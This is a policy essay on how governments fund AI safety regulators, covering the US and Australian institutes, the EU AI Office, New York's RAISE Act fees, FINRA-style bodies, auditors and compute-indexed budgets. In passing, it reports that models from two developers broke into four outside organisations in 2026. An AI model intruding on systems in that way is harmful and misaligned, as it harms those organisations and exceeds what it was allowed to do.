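For fiscal 2026, Congress told the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on the centre without defying Congress.

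A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The amount would stay the same for all six years, so if inflation were 3% a year, $20 million in 2032 would buy what about $17 million buys in 2027.

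Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to slow the bill.

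The centre has had trouble with its leadership as well as its budget. In April 2026 a new director was hired and fired within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

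The administration has also brought the centre closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. The adviser and the director had been helping to run the centre for about six months at the commerce secretary's invitation. Meanwhile, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

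Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a government can take away a body's political independence without cutting its budget, by changing who its staff report to and what they may publish. Publication matters more for the US centre than for a regulator with legal powers, because almost all the centre can do about a dangerous model is inform the public, Congress and other agencies.

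### Australia's institute

Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years. That includes A$3.5 million for the year in which senators questioned the responsible minister, Tim Ayres, about the institute. David Pocock, an independent senator, compared this funding with $120 million a year in the UK and $50 million over five years in Canada. Ayres replied that the institute had received substantial investment, was still recruiting and would grow stronger over time. He also said it would advise the government rather than act as a regulator.

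Pocock's comparison is fair as a measure of ambition. The UK spends about 16 times Australia's yearly average, or about six times as much per person. But a country's population is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. A model sold in both countries is much the same in each, so testing it thoroughly costs the same in Australia as in the UK. Australia would need a far larger budget to repeat the UK's work, and might do better to use the UK's results and spend its own money on risks specific to Australia. It could rely on those results only while the UK shared them.

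### Measuring staff against workload

| Body | Staff | Money | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | over 140 in 2026, including 71 in the safety and compliance units | €46.5m, as reported in 2025 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 250 in 2025, about 90 of them technical | about US$80m a year | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | "tiny", according to the Associated Press | up to US$10m in fiscal 2026 | No |
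| Australian AI Safety Institute | still recruiting | A$29.9m over four years | No |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in the equivalent of the US centre's annual budget about every 80 minutes, but revenue is a poor guide to how much there is to test.

The number of companies is a better measure for the EU AI Office, which has to supervise every developer of general-purpose models on the EU market. If about thirty developers received its August requests, its safety and compliance units have a little over two people per company. The Commission's platform team had nearly six people per service in 2025. Both ratios are rough because many of the thirty developers are probably small and need little attention, while the compliance unit also has other work.

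Counting companies also misses most of the growth in the workload. Suppose that 20 of the safety unit's 36 people evaluate models, and that five developers each release four major models a year. Each model gets one person-year of work. If every developer releases eight models a year instead, each model gets half as much, although the number of companies has not changed and the unit still examines every model.

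Incidents add to the work in the same way. In the summer of 2026, models from just two developers broke into four outside organisations. The law also builds in some of the growth. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so more models will cross that threshold as developers use more compute, unless the Commission raises it. Novelli and colleagues also expect developers to challenge the classification of their models, as Amazon and Zalando challenged their own classification under the Digital Services Act, which would give the Office's lawyers more work.

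These measures fit the other three bodies poorly because those bodies choose their own work. If the UK institute is busy, it can test fewer models or drop a research project. The AI Office has to supervise everyone covered by the Act, and it has also opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses and whistleblowers, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Complaints could crowd out the Office's own investigations, as they did at many data protection authorities.

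### What small teams have achieved

Small teams have still done useful work. The EU AI Office, with about 125 staff, oversaw the writing of a code of practice that tells developers how to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The code also reduces the Office's workload, because the Office has promised to trust signatories more and can send more of its questions to companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta. Relying on the code in this way is safe only if the Office sometimes checks whether signatories do what they promised.

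The UK institute has published Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, although neither had the legal power to demand access. The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating models. This work suits a small expert team because one good test can serve many governments. Checking every year whether thirty companies obey the law needs more people, even with good tests.

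Even a very small body can matter to the industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, much as drug companies asked for a better-funded FDA. A company benefits from a respected government tester if a good result reassures its customers, and a tester that companies use voluntarily cannot block their products.

### Why governments hold back

Obernolte gives one of the better reasons for keeping these budgets small, which is that nobody has run a large AI regulator long enough to know what the work costs. A legislature that guesses high may pay for staff with too little to do. But if lawmakers wait for better information, the budget stays low, and a body with $10 million has little chance to learn what it could do with $100 million.

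Budgets can also grow faster than agencies can hire. Late hiring was one reason the Commission had unspent platform fees in 2025, and the AI Office hired fewer people than it had planned in the same period. If a legislature doubled the Office's budget without changing its pay scales, citizenship rule or short contracts, much of the money might go unspent, which would weaken the Office's next budget request.

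Politics explains more of the American case. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they do it. If it expects companies to police themselves, it has little reason to pay for many inspectors.

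## Fees on frontier AI developers

Jay Obernolte withdrew his proposal for a larger US testing centre because nobody could tell how much money it needed. New York's legislature avoided this problem in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which creates an office to oversee frontier developers and charges the largest of them whatever the office costs to run.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version, Senate Bill 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The sponsors' announcement on behalf of the New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the fee-funded office among the ways the act goes further than California's law.

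### Who pays in New York

The New York State Senate's text of the bill sets two tests, and a company has to pay if it meets both:

1. It has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.
2. It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Few companies will qualify. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reported in July that only a handful of models on the market had exceeded 10^26 operations.

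The second test counts revenue from all of a company's businesses. A company that earns its money from advertising or phones must pay once it trains one large enough model, even if nobody buys the model. A start-up that has spent billions on training but sold little pays nothing. Developers below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the office has to review those reports, so the large developers pay for work that the small ones cause.

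A second bill, RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October 2026, would narrow this gap. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). Spending is a better test than revenue for companies that have not yet released a product, and those may be the ones that outsiders know least about.

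### Who sets the total

The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act, which can include rent and lawyers as well as the office's salaries. The act sets no cap on these charges. Unlike the FDA under its user-fee law, the department does not have to negotiate with the companies.

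The legislature keeps some control, because New York's constitution requires an appropriation before an agency can spend money from a state fund. But legislators have less reason to refuse when companies pay. The department already gets all its funding from assessments on companies and none from the state's general fund, according to the New York State Assembly.

Like any pro rata assessment, the charge does not rise automatically as the industry grows. But the department could decide to spend more without the years of negotiation that the SEC and Ireland's data protection authority have been through.

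### Dividing a $10 million bill

The act does not specify which measure of size should determine the pro rata shares, and the choice greatly affects what each company owes. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers qualify. The table shows what each would owe if the department split the cost equally or by revenue, and how those amounts would change if the largest company, A, then dropped out.

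| Company | Revenue | Equal split | Equal split without A | Split by revenue | Split by revenue without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300bn | $2m | – | $6m | – |
| B | $150bn | $2m | $2.5m | $3m | $7.5m |
| C | $40bn | $2m | $2.5m | $800,000 | $2m |
| D | $9bn | $2m | $2.5m | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| E | $1bn | $2m | $2.5m | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The office receives $10 million in every case, so when one developer leaves, the others cover the gap. Under the revenue split, A's departure raises B's bill by $4.5 million. If E left instead, the others' bills would barely rise under the revenue split, but under the equal split each would pay another $500,000.

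An equal split is simple, and much of the office's work is probably similar for each company. But it charges E 0.2% of its revenue and A less than 0.001%. It also rewards mergers. If C and D combined, their joint bill would fall from $4 million to $2.5 million, while under the revenue split it would stay at $980,000.

The revenue split would make the office depend on A for 60% of its income, at least four times the share that Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor. The danger is smaller than that comparison suggests, because A could not take its fees to another regulator or shrink the budget by leaving. But of the companies paying fees, A would still gain the most from a small office and have the most money to lobby for one.

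As a compromise, New York could split part of the bill equally and the rest by revenue. If half were split equally, A would pay $4 million and E about $1 million. Alternatively, the department could divide the bill in proportion to each company's revenue raised to the power of 0.6, the estimate from bank supervision. A would then pay about $4.7 million and E about $150,000. Nobody has yet measured the equivalent figure for AI developers.

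### What happens to a company that does not pay

A large developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. That is a severe sanction, but the act does not set out how the office would enforce it, and the financial penalties are mild. After a hearing, the office can charge the company "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this as recovery of the unpaid sum. On that reading, a company would owe nothing extra for paying late. If the amount comes on top of the original debt, a late payer would pay double.

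Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, must pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. Anthropic took in about that much every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The attorney general can sue for more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties cover missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, but not unpaid fees.

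### What the department has yet to decide

The office can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the act, and the fee clause leaves a lot for it to settle:

- which measure divides the bill;
- if the measure is revenue, whether it includes income that has nothing to do with AI;
- what a company owes if it first qualifies partway through a year;
- whether companies see a budget in advance and can contest it.

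The department has already introduced fees for cryptocurrency companies by regulation, and its unit for those companies had close to 50 employees at the time, according to the trade site CoinGeek. The EU lost in court over the legal form of its platform levy, so New York would be safer putting its measure in a formal regulation than in a letter or an invoice.

The new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee in September 2026. He is the deputy director, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. The fee clause does not take effect until January, so other money has to cover these first months, as it did for Ofcom's work on online safety.

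The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is unclear whether developers will fund that unit too. The act lets the department recover the cost of "administering" its obligations, which may not cover another agency's lawsuits. If it does not, the department could have plenty of money to find violations while the attorney general's lawyers compete for ordinary state funds to act on them.

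Money will not let the office inspect developers in much depth either. It will receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It can require more reporting by rule, but the act gives it no power to enter a company or test a model. For now, it needs enough staff to read these documents and notice what is missing. RAISE Act 2.0 would require far more, because the office could limit how much computing power a developer uses and would have to understand the developer's training runs well enough to defend that decision in court.

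### California and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the same thresholds, but it does not charge developers for oversight. Developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general enforces the law, so the work is funded from the general budgets of two bodies with many other duties. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the emergency services office also lacks the broad rulemaking power New York's agency has, so it could hardly add a fee on its own.

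Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Much of the paperwork will therefore overlap. A developer can publish one safety framework for all three states, but each state needs people who can judge it. If every state copied New York's fee, a developer would pay several offices to read the same document. That would cost a large developer very little, but it would waste expertise, which is the greater problem, because the states would be competing for the few specialists who can judge these frameworks.

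New York's fee also depends on the RAISE Act surviving. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a court struck down the act, the office would lose its income as well as its duties, and that risk could make it harder to recruit people from well-paid jobs.

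### The federal bills

Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican congressman, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's requirements grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits. The sponsors also wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

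By December, Congress had before it a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law.

A new federal AI regulator could be funded by developers' fees only if it had legal authority both to charge the fees and to spend the proceeds. If it could charge fees but not spend them, it could end up like the SEC in 2001, which collected money it could not use. Without either power, it would depend on yearly appropriations, as the existing testing centre does.

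The three proposals would suit different kinds of fee. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much like the FDA's review of new drugs, so a fee for each application would fit. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks, so a yearly assessment like the one banks pay would fit better. The FRONTIER Act's independent audits would move part of the cost off the public budget if developers paid the auditors directly.

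### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Several people close to the industry would prefer a private regulator modeled on FINRA, which US brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC.

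In Thomas's version, any company with a model trained on 10^26 operations or more would have to join the body. The body would write safety rules, test models and examine developers, including the models they use only internally. A government agency would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals and step in if the body failed to act. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

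The first argument for fees is the cost of hiring specialists. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, many times what the EU AI Office offers, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. At that rate, a hundred specialists would cost $100 million a year, ten times the maximum the US testing centre could receive in fiscal 2026. Five developers could each pay $20 million of that without much trouble.

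He also expects industry experts to write rules faster than an agency could. He admits that they might write one acceptable set and then stop, so he would let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. His other argument is that a private body would be more politically independent, because the President could not remove its board but, since a recent Supreme Court decision, can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

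Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give all these advantages to an ordinary agency, but says it never has. Congress has come closer than he acknowledges with the OCC, which is funded by bank fees and sets its own salaries outside the normal civil service scale. In the UK, the AI Security Institute has recruited many technical specialists while remaining part of government. Neither pays $1 million, so his point about salaries still holds for the most sought-after engineers.

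The private body's speed is also less certain than it looks. US courts do not let a private body make binding rules alone, so the supervising agency would have to approve each one. Thomas would build that agency around the existing testing centre, which has a tenth of the private body's $100 million or less. The agency would have to tell strict rules from weak ones, so it would need funding too.

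The main objection is that the companies would choose and pay their own examiner. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board, much like FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and ten from industry. New independent members would need the approval of both groups, so industry could block anyone it thought hostile, and the independents could block anyone too friendly to industry.

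Electing industry governors may work less well with so few members. FINRA's ten industry governors answer to thousands of brokerage firms, so no single firm has much influence. Five developers electing four or five governors would get roughly one each. Thomas opposes giving every company its own seat, but the elections he proposes could produce almost the same board.

Thomas expects rivalry to help, because each developer wants the others examined closely. That is plausible for a rule that would mainly hurt one competitor, but much less so for a rule that would delay everyone's next model, since the developers would all have the same interest. To reduce any one developer's influence, he would collect the money from companies that sell computing power instead, but some of the largest, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

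### Licensed private auditors

Others want the state to license private auditors and leave most inspections to them. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, and RAISE Act 2.0 would require assessments by state-licensed examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as a company's own researchers, or the companies will run "circles around them".

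Private firms can offer that kind of job more easily than a state can. They can match market salaries, hire abroad and take on staff within weeks. They also solve the funding problem that the SEC and the data protection authorities have repeatedly faced, because developers that release twice as many models buy twice as many audits without a legislature having to vote on it.

But the developer is then the auditor's customer. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and a bank that expected a low rating from one agency could try another. The Senate investigation that examined Washington Mutual also found that the agencies later cut more than 90% of their top ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. Bad incentives and bad models of the housing market both contributed. The comparison fits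 private AI auditors better than a FINRA-style body, because a developer could not switch to a different FINRA.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the state environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI law could use the same method to change auditors' incentives, with developers paying into the pool.

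Pollution is easier to audit than AI, because a second inspector can check the first by measuring the same chimney. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Accountants are licensed under agreed accounting standards, but a state that licensed AI auditors today would first have to help write the standards.

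### Checking the auditors

Auditors reduce the number of inspectors a state needs, but the state still has to license auditors, withdraw licences from those who do poor work, and guarantee access to the models. Snyder said that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in got limited information and only a few days. A licence would not have helped them without a legal right to more information and time.

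The state also has to repeat some audits itself, since otherwise it must rely entirely on the auditor's account of what the developer's models can do. Congress learned this after auditors approved Enron's books. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect company auditors, and funded it mainly through a fee on listed companies and brokers.

Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a thorough audit takes 2,000 hours. The 20 audits would take 40,000 hours a year, or the work of about 25 full-time people. If the state leaves the audits to private firms but repeats four of them in full and spends 200 hours reviewing each of the other 16, it needs 11,200 hours, or seven full-time people.

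That is a large saving, but if each developer releases eight models instead of four, the state will need 14 people instead of seven. Private auditors lower the state's workload, but it still grows at the same rate as the industry's output. The state's staff also have to be good enough to find what a well-paid auditor missed, so the state would still be hiring from the same small group of specialists and would still need a way to pay them.

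## Budgets tied to computing power

Even with private auditors, an AI regulator's workload would grow with the industry. Compute-indexed funding would make its budget grow automatically too, with a formula such as:

budget this year = starting budget × (compute now ÷ compute at the start)^e

The exponent e sets how strongly the budget responds to growth in compute. If compute grows fourfold, the budget grows fourfold when e is 1, doubles when e is 0.5, and does not change when e is 0. An exponent below 1 would make sense if overseeing AI resembles supervising banks, where the hours needed grow more slowly than the banks do.

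No government ties an AI regulator's budget to computing power. The closest proposals use compute to determine which companies have duties or which ones pay, and leave someone else to set the size of the budget.

### Trigger, fee base and index

Compute can determine when a legal duty applies, as in New York's law, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It can also be the basis for charging companies proportional fees, or for setting a regulator's whole budget so that it rises and falls with compute.

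The damage from a false count depends on how the count is used. Suppose five developers use equal amounts of compute and one hides half of what it uses. If that puts it below a trigger, it escapes the duty. If compute is the fee base, its share of the bill falls from 20% to 11% and the other four pay the difference. If compute is the index, the total count falls by 10%, and with an e of 0.5 the regulator loses about 5% of its budget. A single company has a strong reason to cheat on a trigger but little reason to cheat on an index, though the industry as a whole might gain from a low count.

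A levy at a fixed price per unit of compute would both fund the regulator and tie its budget to compute. If compute doubled, so would the regulator's income, which is the same as setting e to 1. A charge on data centres for each megawatt of capacity would work similarly. Thomas proposes an industry-run regulator funded by companies that sell computing power, but its budget would not rise automatically with compute because a government agency would still have to approve it.

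In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy and trade permits for shares of that compute. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Revenue from the permit auctions could pay for audits and testing, especially in countries with little capacity of their own.

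Under a fixed cap, that revenue would depend on the price of permits, not the amount of compute. If the regulator sold 100 permits at $1 million each, it would raise $100 million, but if the price fell to $300,000, it would raise only $30 million to oversee the same training runs. Christoph notes that the EU's carbon market initially issued too many permits, and prices crashed. A regulator funded by permit sales would have lost most of its income for reasons unrelated to its work.

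*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute passes a certain amount. This threshold would trigger regulation, but applying it requires a yearly total for each company, which is also needed to index a regulator's budget.

### Which compute to count

Estimates of how fast compute is growing vary widely because they measure different things. Most current figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and AI models.

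Tying the budget to the number of operations in the largest training run would fit existing laws best, since their thresholds use the same unit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. However, the budget would depend on a single run, and the record could stay flat for two years and then jump tenfold when one company finished a new data centre.

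An index could instead count all the compute used by the developers the law covers, including experiments and failed runs, which comes closer to what a regulator oversees. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Spending tracks compute only roughly, because chips get cheaper for the work they do.

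Outsiders can track chip sales more easily. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Total installed capacity, which adds up the chips already sold, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip data.

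But chips are also used for many things besides running frontier developers' models. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute, so a boom in other uses would raise the budget of a regulator that does not oversee them. Countries would also have to choose whether to count national or global computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A regulator in a country with few data centres would do better with a global count, since it has to test the same models as everyone else.

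The compute that companies use to run models for customers would best indicate how widely people use AI. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6, because newer chips run agents much faster than their raw speed suggests. A budget that grew in proportion to agent capacity would therefore be nearly twice as large after the first year as one that grew in proportion to raw computing power.

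### Five years from $50 million

Suppose a regulator starts with a $50 million budget, the government indexes that budget to the computing power of chips sold, and that computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Compute, relative to the start | Budget if e = 1 | Budget if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50m | $50m |
| 1 | 2.5 | $125m | $79m |
| 2 | 6.3 | $313m | $125m |
| 3 | 15.6 | $781m | $198m |
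| 4 | 39 | $1.95bn | $313m |
| 5 | 98 | $4.9bn | $490m |

At an e of 1, the budget passes that of the whole SEC in the fifth year, which few people would think sensible. Much of the money would also go unspent because the regulator couldn't hire fast enough, as happened with part of the European Commission's platform fees. At an e of 0.5, the budget grows 58% a year, still faster than any of the older regulators has managed for long.

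The result depends just as much on which measure is used. The next table gives the budget after five years under each measure, if that measure's recent growth continued.

| Measure | Growth a year | Budget if e = 1 | Budget if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.5 times | $4.9bn | $490m |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | $12bn | $780m |
| All installed chips | 3.3 times | $20bn | $990m |
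| Largest training run | 4 times | $51bn | $1.6bn |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | $103bn | $2.3bn |

None of these rates is likely to last five years, and growth in chip sales has already slowed a great deal since 2023. But legislators would have to choose a measure and an exponent at the start, and two reasonable people could make choices that lead to a fivefold difference in budgets without noticing that they disagreed.

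### Caps, floors and averages

A cap on yearly budget growth protects whoever funds the regulator. If the budget could rise by at most 40% a year, the regulator with an e of 0.5 would have about $270 million after five years instead of $490 million. The budget would hit the cap every year, so compute would affect it only if compute growth fell below about twofold a year. A government that wants 40% growth a year could set that rate in law without tying the budget to compute.

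A budget floor would protect the regulator when chip sales fall. Without one, and with an e of 0.5, its budget would fall 29% if sales halved. Sales can drop for ordinary reasons, such as customers waiting for a new generation of chips, which is one explanation Epoch AI gives for signs of a recent slowdown. They could also drop because developers were failing, when the regulator might have more work to do. During the financial crisis, bank supervisors had the most to do when the banks were weakest. The simplest floor would keep the budget from falling below the previous year's. Indexing the budget to installed chips also helps, because the total falls only when companies retire old chips faster than they buy new ones.

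Averaging the index over several years smooths out jumps. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Suppose the whole index doubled for one year and then fell back. With an e of 1 and no averaging, the $50 million regulator would get $100 million for only one year, which is too short a time to hire permanent staff. With a three-year average, it would get about $67 million a year for three years. Averaging does not slow the budget's growth when the index grows steadily, provided the starting figure is also an average.

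### Whether compute tracks the work

A budget formula tied to computing power can work as designed and still fund the wrong amount of regulatory work if models become more capable without using more compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

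backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, an index based on the largest training run might have barely moved in the year when models from two developers broke into four outside organisations.

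Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one family of models, and now thinks some models in it took less than 10^26. If a government had based an index on the higher guess and then corrected it to a third of that value, a regulator with an e of 0.5 would have lost 42% of its budget, even though only the estimate had changed.

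Compute understates progress because developers keep learning to do more with it. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to develop a model of a given capability by a factor of about three each year. A developer that used the same amount of compute for five years could train far more capable models at the end than at the start, but a compute index would show no change.

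Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities depend on the compute it uses in answering as well as in training. Their example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before replying and does better when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill from that year.

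Compute can also overstate how much work regulators have. If a developer runs ten times as many copies of a model it has already released, inspectors do not have to evaluate the model ten times. They may have more incidents to investigate and more users to hear from, but probably not ten times as many.

An index of all compute would probably overpay a regulator in years when developers mainly added customers, and underpay it when they found a better training method. These errors would not necessarily cancel out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a member of the testing organisation METR, who thinks gains in compute efficiency explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If he is right, the budget would fall furthest behind when the regulator had the most new developments to keep up with.

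### Gaming the count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) examines how developers could make a model look cheaper than it was. They could leave out discarded experiments, or train a large "teacher" model and count only the smaller model that learned from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, a figure that left out the more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3.

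One proposal would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, except on work that only reduces risks to society. Developers would file itemised reports that auditors could check, and laws would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, since one is often easier to verify than the other. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, has suggested narrower rules that exclude abandoned branches and repeated work.

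For a budget index, switching methods matters more than which method the regulator uses. If a government switched from the broad count to the forum's narrow one in the third year, measured compute would drop immediately, and so would the budget. The law would have to require the starting figure to be recalculated whenever the method changed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a definition of training compute has to settle, such as whether to count work repeated after a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count the compute a model uses to generate training data for the next one. If models go on learning after release, all the compute that runs them might count as training.

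The unit of computing power is also ambiguous, because chips do more operations per second with short numbers than with longer, more precise ones. Nesov estimates that older Nvidia chips do about twice as many with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and that Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. An index that counted all operations alike would rise as developers moved to shorter numbers, even if they used the same chips.

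Many of these problems shrink if the index counts all the computing power a covered company uses. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield try to define which computing power goes toward making AI more capable. They note that the simplest definition would include all of an AI company's work, but reject it because it would leave companies no room for safety research. A budget index does not restrict research, so a regulator could use that definition. Companies could still move work to partners or subsidiaries that the law does not cover.

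Outside estimates of chip sales do not rely on the developers, but they have wide margins of error. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 of its main AI chips, with a likely range of 580,000 to 800,000. Its figure for one of Google's chips is about 300,000, with a range of 180,000 to 440,000. It warns against taking its ranges for Huawei "too literally". The sales figures come from manufacturers' financial reports, whose periods do not always match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales were spread evenly within each period.

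### The case for a rough index

Supporters of an index can concede most of this. A fixed appropriation also relies on a guess, that the regulator's work will not grow until a legislature revisits the budget. After five years of rapid growth, a formula that is 50% too high or too low may still be closer to what the regulator needs than the original $50 million. An index has to be roughly right, measurable, and hard to cut unnoticed.

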